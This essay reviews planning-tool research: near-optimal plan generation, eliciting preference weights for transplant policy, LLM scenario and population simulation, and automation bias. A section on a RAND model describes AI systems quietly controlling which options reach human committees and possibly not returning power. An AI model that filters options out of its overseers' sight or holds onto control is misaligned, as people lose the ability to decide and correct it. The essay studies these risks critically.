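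### Plans that cost a little more

A filter can be too strict even when everyone agrees on the objectives, because models always leave something out. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, warned that these omissions can put the best plan in the "inferior region", among the plans that a multi-objective analysis discards. Plan R falls in this region when the analysis leaves out the wetland. Brill wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and prompt human creativity.

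Energy modellers now do this under the name Modeling to Generate Alternatives. They first find the plan with the lowest cost, then accept any workable plan x for which

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest cost

where ε is the extra cost they will tolerate, such as 0.05 or 0.1. Next they tell the computer to stop minimising cost and find the acceptable plan that differs most from the one they have. They repeat this until they have a varied set. Features that appear in every plan are "must-haves", and those that appear in none are "must-avoids".

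Planners have good reasons to distrust the single cheapest plan. According to *ORACLE* (2025), a paper on a newer search method, all models contain simplifications, so modellers can be confident that this plan would not really be the cheapest, and social or political obstacles can rule it out anyway. Evelina Trutnevyte also found that a real electricity system developed quite differently from the path that would have cost least.

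Accepting a slightly higher cost can give people more plans to choose from. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) cites an earlier study of American electricity that required an 80 per cent cut in emissions and produced 28 alternative solutions, each costing less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest. If the study's model is roughly right, cost alone gives little reason to insist on any one of them. But the model treated the United States as a single point on the map, so the solutions could not show which regions would get the power stations.

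*G-ORACLE* (2026) describes later work by Sasse and Trutnevyte that found trade-offs between low cost and regional fairness among near-optimal plans. Other researchers computed the near-optimal plans for each of many historical weather years and kept only those that appeared in every year's set. This is a demanding test of robustness that needs no probabilities.

The size of ε is a value judgement, because it limits what people can pay for anything the model doesn't measure. With an ε of 10 per cent, the valley's planners would reject every plan above 11 million dollars, including R and also Q, which halves the expected deaths. It also matters which lowest cost the limit is based on. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing fuels made with electricity, sets a separate limit for each of eight import routes, 10 per cent above that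 route's lowest cost. If one route costs at least 100 and another at least 150, a design that costs 160 counts as near-optimal on the second route, although it is far above the first route's limit of 110.

G-ORACLE also mentions attempts to combine this idea with several objectives, which would help the valley more. If planners kept every plan that costs at most 10 per cent more than a Pareto-optimal plan and leads to at most one more death, R would stay on the list because it is that close to Q. Even if nobody had thought of the wetland beforehand, a resident who knows the place could then point out what R is good for.

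The alternatives can still be a skewed sample. Reviews cited in ORACLE found that the usual methods rarely guarantee that their plans cover the near-optimal set or represent it without bias. ORACLE and G-ORACLE aim to map the set to a chosen accuracy and then draw plans from it. Even with full coverage, someone has to define what makes plans "most different". A program that compares only technologies treats two plans with the same number of wind turbines as identical, even if they put the turbines beside different villages, which matters to the people who live there.

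### Learning people's weights from their choices

Researchers can infer people's weights from a series of simple choices instead of asking for the weights directly. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for heart transplants in the United States, where a policy determines which waiting patient receives each donated heart. They asked people about the results that a whole policy would produce. The existing approach asks which attribute of a patient matters more, such as blood type or distance from the donor, and Zilberstein and colleagues object that these questions are about the means when they should be about the ends.

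Each question presents two options, each with a possible set of results for six outcomes. In one example, the second option gains 0.7 more years of life per donor and has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. It also has 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. The respondent picks an option or answers that the two are too close to call.

The method assumes that each person judges a policy by a weighted sum of the six outcomes. Each answer rules out the weights that would have led to a different answer, much as choosing Q over P rules out any value below $1 million for preventing a death. The program asks up to 30 questions, each comparing a pair of policies chosen to split the remaining possible weights near the middle. If the weights are still too uncertain, a second stage starts with a fine grid of candidate weights, asks more questions, and removes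 the candidates that the answers rule out.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that

distance between estimated and true weights ≤ ε

after a number of questions whose expected value they can also bound. (They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, and ε, which has nothing to do with extra cost here, was 0.05 in the study.) The proof requires the person to have fixed weights of this simple form and to answer every question in line with them. Some such restriction is hard to avoid. If people could value the outcomes in any way at all, as long as more of a good thing was never worse, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

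Real respondents did not meet the conditions perfectly. Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the survey, answering 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Zilberstein and colleagues left out people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. They then asked each respondent ten more random questions, and the estimated weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers. When they accepted either answer for pairs with nearly equal estimated scores, the figure rose to 91 per cent, so most of the errors were on those pairs. Language models that were also given the respondents' written explanations predicted no better than the simple weights.

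The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights, trained a policy to maximise the resulting score, and tested it on a simulation of April to December 2019 built from historical data.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
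| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The new policy does better than the current one on every outcome except distance. It reached 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect hindsight, against 66 per cent for the current policy. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain reached 92 per cent without asking anybody about the other five outcomes. The elicited weights made the clearest difference for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 60.8 per cent under the simple rule. The hindsight percentages measure how well a policy does by the average weights of 26 academics, which are a weak basis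 for deciding who gets a heart.

### Combining the answers

Zilberstein and colleagues chose the average because the resulting policy maximises the sum of everyone's estimated satisfaction, but they acknowledge that many other methods are possible. The average weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, who are hard to match with a donor, was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A few respondents probably cared a great deal about these patients while many gave them little weight. If one person in five gives an outcome a weight of 0.5 and the others give it nothing, the average is 0.1 but the median is 0, so a policy based on the median would ignore that outcome.

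The method in their appendix scales each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1, then averages them. This gives more influence to people who spread their concern widely, which few respondents would guess from the questions. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six outcomes. The method puts 41 per cent of their combined weight on years of life, but the figure would be 58 per cent if each person's weights were scaled to add up to 1 instead.

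*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses software that must serve several people at once, and reports Seth Baum's argument that any rule for combining their preferences is a moral choice by the designer. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, does not provide a neutral rule, because its theorems show that no rule can satisfy every condition people would reasonably want. The paper describes approval voting as one alternative, in which each person accepts or rejects each option. A planning agency could use this on a shortlist of plans without estimating any weights, though it would not learn how strongly anyone felt.

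Averaging people's weights also reduces the set of plans back to one best plan. That may be acceptable for donor hearts, since somebody must allocate each one within hours, but a river authority choosing a flood plan for 50 years has time to show people where their weights differ.

### Control over the list

Whoever writes the shortlist has agenda control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) traces this idea to the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who added it to the standard account of power in 1962.

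The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory to model this and other ways in which people could lose control of collective decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can make an option win whenever they all prefer it to the alternative. On a five-member committee with majority rule, any three members are decisive, so there are ten minimal coalitions, which would stop being decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

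They identify three routes by which AI reduces human agency, and each could affect a flood committee:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions, for example because software now settles routine matters that the committee used to vote on.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power. If they held two of the five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions would consist entirely of people.
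- **AI agenda control:** five people keep their seats and votes, but an AI system shapes which plans reach them.

Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people don't know about the options an AI has excluded. In the valley, all five members might prefer R to Q and still be unable to choose R. Counting votes among the listed plans would not reveal this loss of human power. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, but a committee choosing between two nearly identical plans could meet any such minimum. Their proposal to test when AI systems shape the alternatives is more useful here, provided the test covers workable plans that never reached the committee. It should also cover ordinary software, since a simple filter on cost and deaths removes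 R as effectively as an AI would.

The model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux derive this end state from the model's mathematical structure, and monitors can use it as a fixed point to measure how far away a government is. The derivation does not establish that any government is moving toward that point, or how fast. The approach also assumes that decisive coalitions describe well how institutions decide, which is easier to defend for a committee with formal votes than for an agency where influence depends on who drafts the briefing.

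The argument that people could not recover from the end state is less formal. Boudreaux expects that AI systems in control might not give power back, that people might have lost the skills to take it back, and that removing the systems from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. The loss of skills is the easiest of these to check today. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A river authority could do this by asking its staff to draw up a shortlist without the software.

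## Language models that write scenarios and simulate populations

The methods described so far need specialists to write equations, list objectives and set ranges before any simulation can start. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can now do part of this work from a plain-language description. They can draft scenarios, turn people's accounts of a problem into a simulation model, and simulate the people a policy would affect. They save time largely by filling in whatever nobody has specified, which can include choices that people would otherwise have discussed.

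| Use | What people supply | What the language model may fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting scenarios | A situation and a proposed action | Who matters, what they would do, and what follows |
| Building a simulation model | A description of the problem | Objectives, uncertainties, and whose interests appear |
| Simulating a population | A policy and a list of groups | How people in each group behave, and how much they differ |

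### Drafting scenarios

Organisations usually write scenarios in workshops, where a small group picks the main drivers of change and produces three to five stories. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), from a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes "scenario planning on tap" instead. It would work roughly like this:

1. The user describes a situation and a possible action.
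2. The system suggests missing details, and the user picks among them or lets them vary.
3. The system identifies the main actors and forces.
4. Language models play the actors, while a "game master" program judges what follows from their decisions.
5. The system repeats this hundreds of times, looks for patterns, and reports how likely each outcome is.

In a workshop, participants would argue about the actors and the consequences of each move. Here the system chooses them, and the user can question them only afterwards. Forethought warns that a systematic bias in the game master would contaminate everything that follows, and repetition would not remove it. If the game master assumes that governments always honour treaties, none of 500 runs will include a broken treaty. If 300 of those runs end in a water-sharing agreement, the 60 per cent describes the system's output. A reader who treats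 it as the probability of an agreement makes the same mistake as readers of the IPCC's averages.

Checking the stories is also hard, because nobody can compare a scenario for 2030 with events until 2030. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using language models whose training data stops before those events. It also argues, more modestly, that even an unvalidated tool could help people consider futures they would have missed. That is reasonable as long as people treat the stories as prompts for discussion.

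### Deciding when two scenarios differ

Automated planners, an older kind of AI, leave more of these choices to the analyst. They search for sequences of permitted actions and need no language model. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a planner to generate scenarios. The analyst lists the possible events, the conditions and effects of each, and what every actor wants. The analyst also specifies the organisation's concerns, the outcome it expects, the drivers that distinguish one future from another, and the maximum number of events in a story. A script sets the starting position from news data and other records.

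The running example simplifies an exercise in which the oil company Shell considered possible oil shocks before the 1973 embargo. Its two drivers are whether the cartel of oil producers stays united and whether the region goes to war. In one story war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In another the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. Two scenarios count as different only if at least one driver ends with a different value, so if two stories reach the same end and differ only in whether the war or the split came first, the program keeps one of them.

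Each story must also be consistent, plausible, relevant and challenging. Plausible means roughly that actors have reasons for what they do and that events connect. For a story to be relevant, at least one of the organisation's concerns must change. For it to be challenging, at least one driver must end differently than the organisation expected.

IBM's earlier Scenario Planning Advisor, as Abdelwahed and colleagues describe it, turns experts' estimates of likelihood into costs, finds many low-cost plans, and groups similar ones into scenarios. An algorithm therefore sets the boundaries between scenarios after the search, and futures that experts think unlikely rank lower. In Polyscene, the analyst sets those boundaries before the search, and the program doesn't rank the results.

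Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from 1 January 2021. With up to five events per story, it produced eight scenarios in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026, and none of the other ten had. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time. But the starting position recorded seven pairs as tense or hostile, including the three that fought, and five chosen at random from those seven would include all three 29 per cent of the time. The researchers also built the model after the wars had begun, and they don't present the comparison as a standalone test. Some of the stories are also odd. In the one that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals for help to Iran, which the starting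 position lists as hostile to it.

The limit on events excluded a future that occurred. The program needed seven events to reach a scenario in which Russia was fighting Ukraine while Iran was fighting the United States, as happened in June 2025. In a second study, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023. They missed the factory stoppages at Tesla, Volvo Cars and others in January 2024, because a stoppage in the model takes at least six events and the limit was five.

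The relevance test also involves a value judgement. The shipping study's only concern was a company's stock of parts, so the program would reject a story in which attacks killed sailors but the stock held out. Critics can at least find that rule in the file and change it, whereas there might be no rule to find if a language model left the sailors out of its story. But a language model might well have produced a scenario in which cargo avoided the Panama Canal by rail, as the shipping company Maersk's did in 2024. Polyscene could not, because nobody had put a railway in its underlying model.

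### Turning descriptions into models

The two kinds of AI can work together, with a language model translating people's descriptions into the formal terms that other software needs. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested something similar for participatory modelling, in which people affected by a decision help analysts build the model. They wrote a sequence of instructions for ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, a fast language model from OpenAI:

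1. Identify the objectives, decisions, uncertainties and other parts of the problem.
2. Describe the problem from the perspectives of different parties.
3. Combine the perspectives into one model.
4. Write the model as a computer program.

Researchers checked the result of each step and asked for corrections. They used two invented problems, one about a polluted lake and one about a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. They tried both a full and a short description of the market problem, and ran each of the three versions four times.

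ChatGPT eventually identified every component the researchers wanted. The first step needed an average of less than one correction with the full description and 4.5 with the short one. ChatGPT's first attempt from the short description left out how to calculate demand, how the producers behave, and the penalty for delivering too little power. Combining the perspectives needed no corrections. Writing the program for the lake needed an average of 2.5 corrections, and the errors included an incorrect random distribution for natural pollution.

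One of the lake errors shows why the checking matters. Pollution in the lake follows the rule

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q ÷ (1 + X(t)^q) − b × X(t) + ε(t)

X is the amount of pollution in year t, a is what the town adds, and ε is what arrives naturally. The fraction is the pollution that the lake recycles, q controls how sharply recycling rises, and b is the share of pollution the lake removes. Once pollution passes the threshold where recycling equals removal, the damage is irreversible. If q is 2, the threshold is about 0.54 when b is 0.42 and about 0.33 when b is 0.3. ChatGPT at first treated the threshold as a constant. A tool with that error could test a future in which the lake removes pollution slowly, let pollution reach 0.5, and report that the lake was safe.

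Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but better coding would not settle whose interests the lake model includes. Pei and colleagues named two perspectives, "local community" and "environmental regulator", and left ChatGPT to define them. It defined the community as industry and farming that profit from pollution. People who swim in the lake or drink from it would presumably belong to the community too, but the researchers do not report correcting this definition.

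Pei and colleagues judged each answer by whether it matched the problem they had in mind. This makes errors easy to count, but it can count a useful suggestion as an error. Working from the short market description, ChatGPT proposed that some supposedly constant quantities might shift over the long term, and the researchers had it remove this suggestion. A planner worried about overlooking possible futures might have kept it. No real stakeholders took part, so the study can't show whether residents would recognise their problem in the finished model. The researchers recommend the method only for a first draft, which experts would then check and complete.

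### A stand-in for the public

To simulate a population, researchers typically write a profile for each simulated person and instruct a language model to respond as that person would. They present a policy, let these agents act or talk to one another, and count the results. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) give the example of a crowd at a large event, which planners could simulate to find weak points in an evacuation. Older crowd models need someone to write down how people move, whereas a language model generates the behaviour from the profiles the analyst writes.

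Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, use a simpler design in which one language model stands in for the average member of the public. They studied three harms that AI could do through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had earlier suggested measures against each, 31 of them for political manipulation, which gives more than two billion possible combinations. For each combination it tries, the program has a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Another model rates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after. The program scores the combination as

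α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

and then breeds new combinations from the better ones, much like the evolutionary searches for flood plans. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves, while public support came from a survey. The best combination depended heavily on the three weights.

| What counts | α, β, γ | Average number of measures | Fall in severity (on a scale of 1 to 5) |
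|---|---|---|---|
| All three about equally | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm only | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public support | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |

Three measures achieved about 95 per cent of the reduction that eleven did. The other eight may add little, or a language model told to rewrite a story with sensible policies in force may improve the outcome whatever the policies are.

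Barnett and colleagues make users choose the weights before the search so that their priorities are explicit. The cost ratings had a less visible effect. Whenever cost counted, the program left out any measure that at least one of the four researchers had judged legally or technically impossible. This removed nine of the 31 measures against political manipulation, including a proposal that social media companies label AI-generated posts. Barnett and colleagues call this proposal infeasible because nobody can reliably identify all such posts, but some voters might have settled for labels on most of them. Such a veto is agenda control, even though the researchers intended it as a check on feasibility.

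### Whether simulated people answer as real ones do

Barnett and colleagues compared their model's ratings with those of 109 Americans, who each read six of 18 stories, so about 36 people rated each story. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These results are respectable, but 18 stories are too few for precise estimates. If each story counts as one observation, the true correlation for plausibility could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

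The people also disagreed with one another. In an earlier set of 234 stories, with six or seven raters each, the average agreement between raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A model can come close to the average of such a group without resembling anyone in it. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, and the model matched no group significantly better than another. But only about 12 per cent of the participants, roughly 13 people, were Black, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

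The comparison tested whether the model rates stories as people do, not whether the policies would work, because another language model had written the policies' effects into the stories. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, and they expect policymakers to test promising measures by other means.

Their review of earlier research supports this. Language models do fairly well on averages, social norms and the effects of experimental treatments, and can sometimes predict those effects better than human forecasters. They do worse on how particular groups behave, especially marginalised ones, and can portray members of a group as too alike or as caricatures. In public planning, the people who differ from the average may matter most. For example, if 50 of a town's 1,000 households have no car, a simulation in which every household drives away from a flood is right about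 95 per cent of households but wrong about all 50 that need a bus.

Simulated responses to different policies are also hard to check because governments usually carry out only one policy, so nobody sees what people would have done under the others. Luo and colleagues also note that many commercial services selling "synthetic audiences" use undisclosed methods and offer little help in checking their answers against real data. A planner can still test part of a simulation, for instance by checking whether it reproduces a past evacuation. But a match is weaker evidence that the simulation is right about a different town or about people missing from the records.

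### Three preconditions

Luo and colleagues propose three conditions for using these simulations in policy. They worry both that simulations may be wrong and that accurate ones may be dangerous. A model of how immigrants behave could help a government improve their access to housing and health care, but it could also help the government plan deportations.

The first condition is that nobody should treat a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical result. The records used to check it may reflect discrimination. If a city has long refused services to a neighbourhood, a simulation based on its records may show that residents seldom use services, and officials may cite this as a reason to provide none. More of the same data would not help with this bias. Luo and colleagues would not give such simulations a significant role in policy unless developers check them against what the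 community reports, collect data with the community's participation, and disclose which differences between people the model can't capture. Otherwise, the policy record should state prominently that the results don't apply to that group.

The second is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Affected people should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. They should also help check the model, receive the results in plain language, and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation.

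The third is accountability. The official record should identify who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and checked it. The organisation that commissions it should not control the checking, and people harmed by the resulting decision need a way to challenge it. In the United States, discrimination law generally requires a decision traceable to an identifiable person or body. If the important choices are made inside a simulation, there may be no such decision to challenge.

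The study by Barnett and colleagues does fairly well on participation because members of the public proposed and rated the measures. But GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the stories that prompted their suggestions, and the researchers set the weights, judged the costs and checked their own rating model. This is fine for a proof of concept, but a government that used the results to choose a policy would fail the requirement for independent checking.

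The proposal by Luo and colleagues seems too strict in treating any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about themselves, and may sincerely say they would leave before a flood and then stay. The proposal may also be too weak, because participation does little to prevent misuse. A government planning deportations is unlikely to invite immigrants to help design its model, and it could do more harm if it obtained a model that immigrants had helped make more accurate.

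### Cheap foresight

The strongest reason to relax these conditions is that careful foresight is expensive, so many small organisations do without it. One run of the method used by Barnett and colleagues cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, written by the developer of an AI agent for scenario planning, claims that the agent finished a multi-day analysis in 15 minutes. Queensland University of Technology's *Outsmarting uncertainty* advertises a 60 per cent cost reduction, though it adds that people can't delegate foresight entirely to machines. The 15-minute and 60 per cent figures come from people promoting the approach, and neither measures whether decisions improved.

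Forethought argues that such tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, because widely shared analysis makes it harder for powerful groups to exploit what others don't know. George Shinkle, a professor quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, says AI is "quietly democratising foresight" by giving any manager what only specialists used to have. But the OECD's *instant scenarios*, which describes a trial of AI-written scenarios for public bodies, calls the techniques "experimental and unproven" and addresses its advice to experienced futurists, who are best able to spot a bad scenario but need the least help writing one.

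Strict preconditions for using simulations could make access to them less equal. A national ministry can pay for co-design and independent checks, but a village council worried about a flood wall probably can't. If both have to meet the same standard for every use, only the ministry will have simulations. Luo and colleagues offer a way around this by applying their conditions to the use of simulations in consequential decisions, not to the technology itself. Villagers could then use a cheap tool to look for a future the ministry had missed, while the ministry would have to meet the full conditions before citing a simulation as grounds for flooding their land. Keeping the two uses apart is difficult, because a rough result that enters the record can become the baseline for later work.

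Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, which would leave time for voluntary rules to become established. Governments have adopted AI in general faster than that. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a British report in which 37 per cent of government departments were already using AI and another 37 per cent were testing it or planning to use it. Few of those uses are likely to be population simulations, but a department that already has a language model can use it to simulate the public's reaction without buying anything new.

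### What people gain by doing it together

Generating scenarios with software may also lose the main benefit of scenario planning. A reader with experience in the field, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, argues that this benefit often comes from putting the right people in a room to think about the future for a while. If software does the work, senior officials may lose practice at imagining futures and feel less concern for future generations. The range of options may also narrow because people with local knowledge no longer take part. A sympathetic reply suggested building tools that help people do more scenario planning. The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether an organisation short of time and money would use the saved hours for something else.

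This is an argument from experience, and research on workshops gives it only limited support. Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision, citing a 2023 review of reviews by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette. Workshops, like language models, can focus too much on familiar futures, and they usually exclude most of the people affected. But the review addresses only part of the objection. Even if a workshop doesn't reduce its members' biases, a flood engineer may learn there that the bus company has no drivers at night, or two agencies may gain a reason to trust each other during a flood.

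There are also options between a full workshop and software that writes the scenarios alone. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, argue that managers can build scenarios with less time and fewer resources, and a shorter process can still involve the people who will use the results. A planning office could test how much their involvement matters by having half its teams write their own scenarios before seeing the software's, giving the other half only the software's, and counting how many weaknesses each group finds in the same plan.

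## How people respond when a tool recommends a plan

Many planning tools finish by marking one plan as the best, and an official then approves it. The official has made the decision in more than the legal sense only if a different recommendation could have led them to respond differently. For example, an official might approve plan Q, the safer of the valley's two listed flood plans, because the software recommends it. The choice was theirs if they would have rejected a recommendation of P and had the time and authority to do so, but if they would have approved P just as readily, the recommendation determined the outcome. The paperwork looks the same in both cases, so researchers have had to run experiments to tell them apart.

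### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that also reviews research on people, describes errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem the machine did not flag. A planner who approves a plan based on a faulty runoff figure makes an error of commission, while one who never asks about a wetland because no warning appeared makes an error of omission.

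People also reject good advice, often because of false alarms. If a tool recommends three early releases at the imaginary dam and none of the storms arrives, an operator who had to explain the lost water to farmers will probably hesitate over the fourth. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm's advice even though it was more accurate on average than human predictions. They were more reluctant to use it in tasks that required subjective or moral judgement.

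How people respond to a tool's advice depends heavily on how hard it is to check. In the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone, but they can also increase it. An official can check a table of three plans in a few minutes but can't check 500 simulations. A fluent explanation of why one plan ranked first may therefore make the official trust the recommendation more without being better informed.

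The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, and that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. Caosun and Aral (2026) report in *The Augmentation Trap* that neither training nor experience reliably removes the bias, and that users who check carefully at first tend to stop as they become familiar with the system.

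Users may lose skill as well as attention. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose own judgement gradually worsened as they used AI support. In Caosun and Aral's mathematical model, an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up with half of their potential skill. That figure follows from the model's assumptions about learning, not from measurement.

### What 106 experiments found

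Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

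The standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are. If it is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The full formula for g also includes a small correction for small samples.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

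The result depended heavily on which party that was. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the same experimental design produced both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
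| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This complicates human oversight, because an agency has the most reason to buy software for tasks that the software does better than the staff who would review it.

The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party by 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as text or images, it did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving a plan from a shortlist is a decision task, while inventing a new one, such as the early-release plan for the dam, is closer to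 creation. The finding modestly supports using tools more to invent plans than to pick them.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and most agencies would use a planning tool the same way. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference. But results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to the results in any one office.

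### What changed with newer models

The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made small checks. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Comparison (Hedges' g) | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
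| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The rest of the pattern is much the same, except that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and dividing a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these as ideas to test in new experiments. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models they cover are older than those in use at the end of 2026. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, the 2024 results suggest that the shortfall will grow.

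Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people reasoning problems and let some of them consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people got about 46 per cent right working alone, 71 per cent with a correct chatbot and about 31 per cent with a wrong one. In the first study, people who opened the chat followed wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when its answers were wrong, so an official who feels sure about a recommendation may not have checked it.

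Other experiments found much less deference. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people making a pension choice barely moved toward the AI's recommendation. Someone who started 10 points further from it than another person finished about 9 points further away, and a written rationale made no clear difference. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast in a municipal task, saw advice from two AI sources, and still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. People in both experiments had answered before they saw the advice, which may have made them harder to persuade, although the tasks also differed from Shaw and Nave's in many other ways.

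### Advice on questions with no correct answer

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested advice on a question that, unlike the bird and reasoning tasks, has no right answer. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing. The researchers varied whether the advice included reasons and whether it came from ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share who judged that pushing was right.

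| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The last column is the share of people whose answer depended on the advice, assuming nobody did the opposite of what they were told. Bare advice worked as well as reasoned advice, so the arguments can't explain most of the effect. This matters because someone persuaded by a good argument can still call the conclusion their own. Krügel and colleagues think that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant and that any advice offers them a way out. People who followed the advice also rated it as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from the moral advisor, which looks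 like justification after the fact. The ChatGPT answers date from December 2022, and later versions no longer favored either side of this dilemma.

Venerina and colleagues got a different result when they tested the effect of giving reasons. They played recorded answers to moral dilemmas to people who believed an AI was speaking. A voice that added a sentence or two of justification swayed people more than one that gave only answers, and about as much as a unanimous group of actors did. It is therefore unsettled whether reasons make advice more influential.

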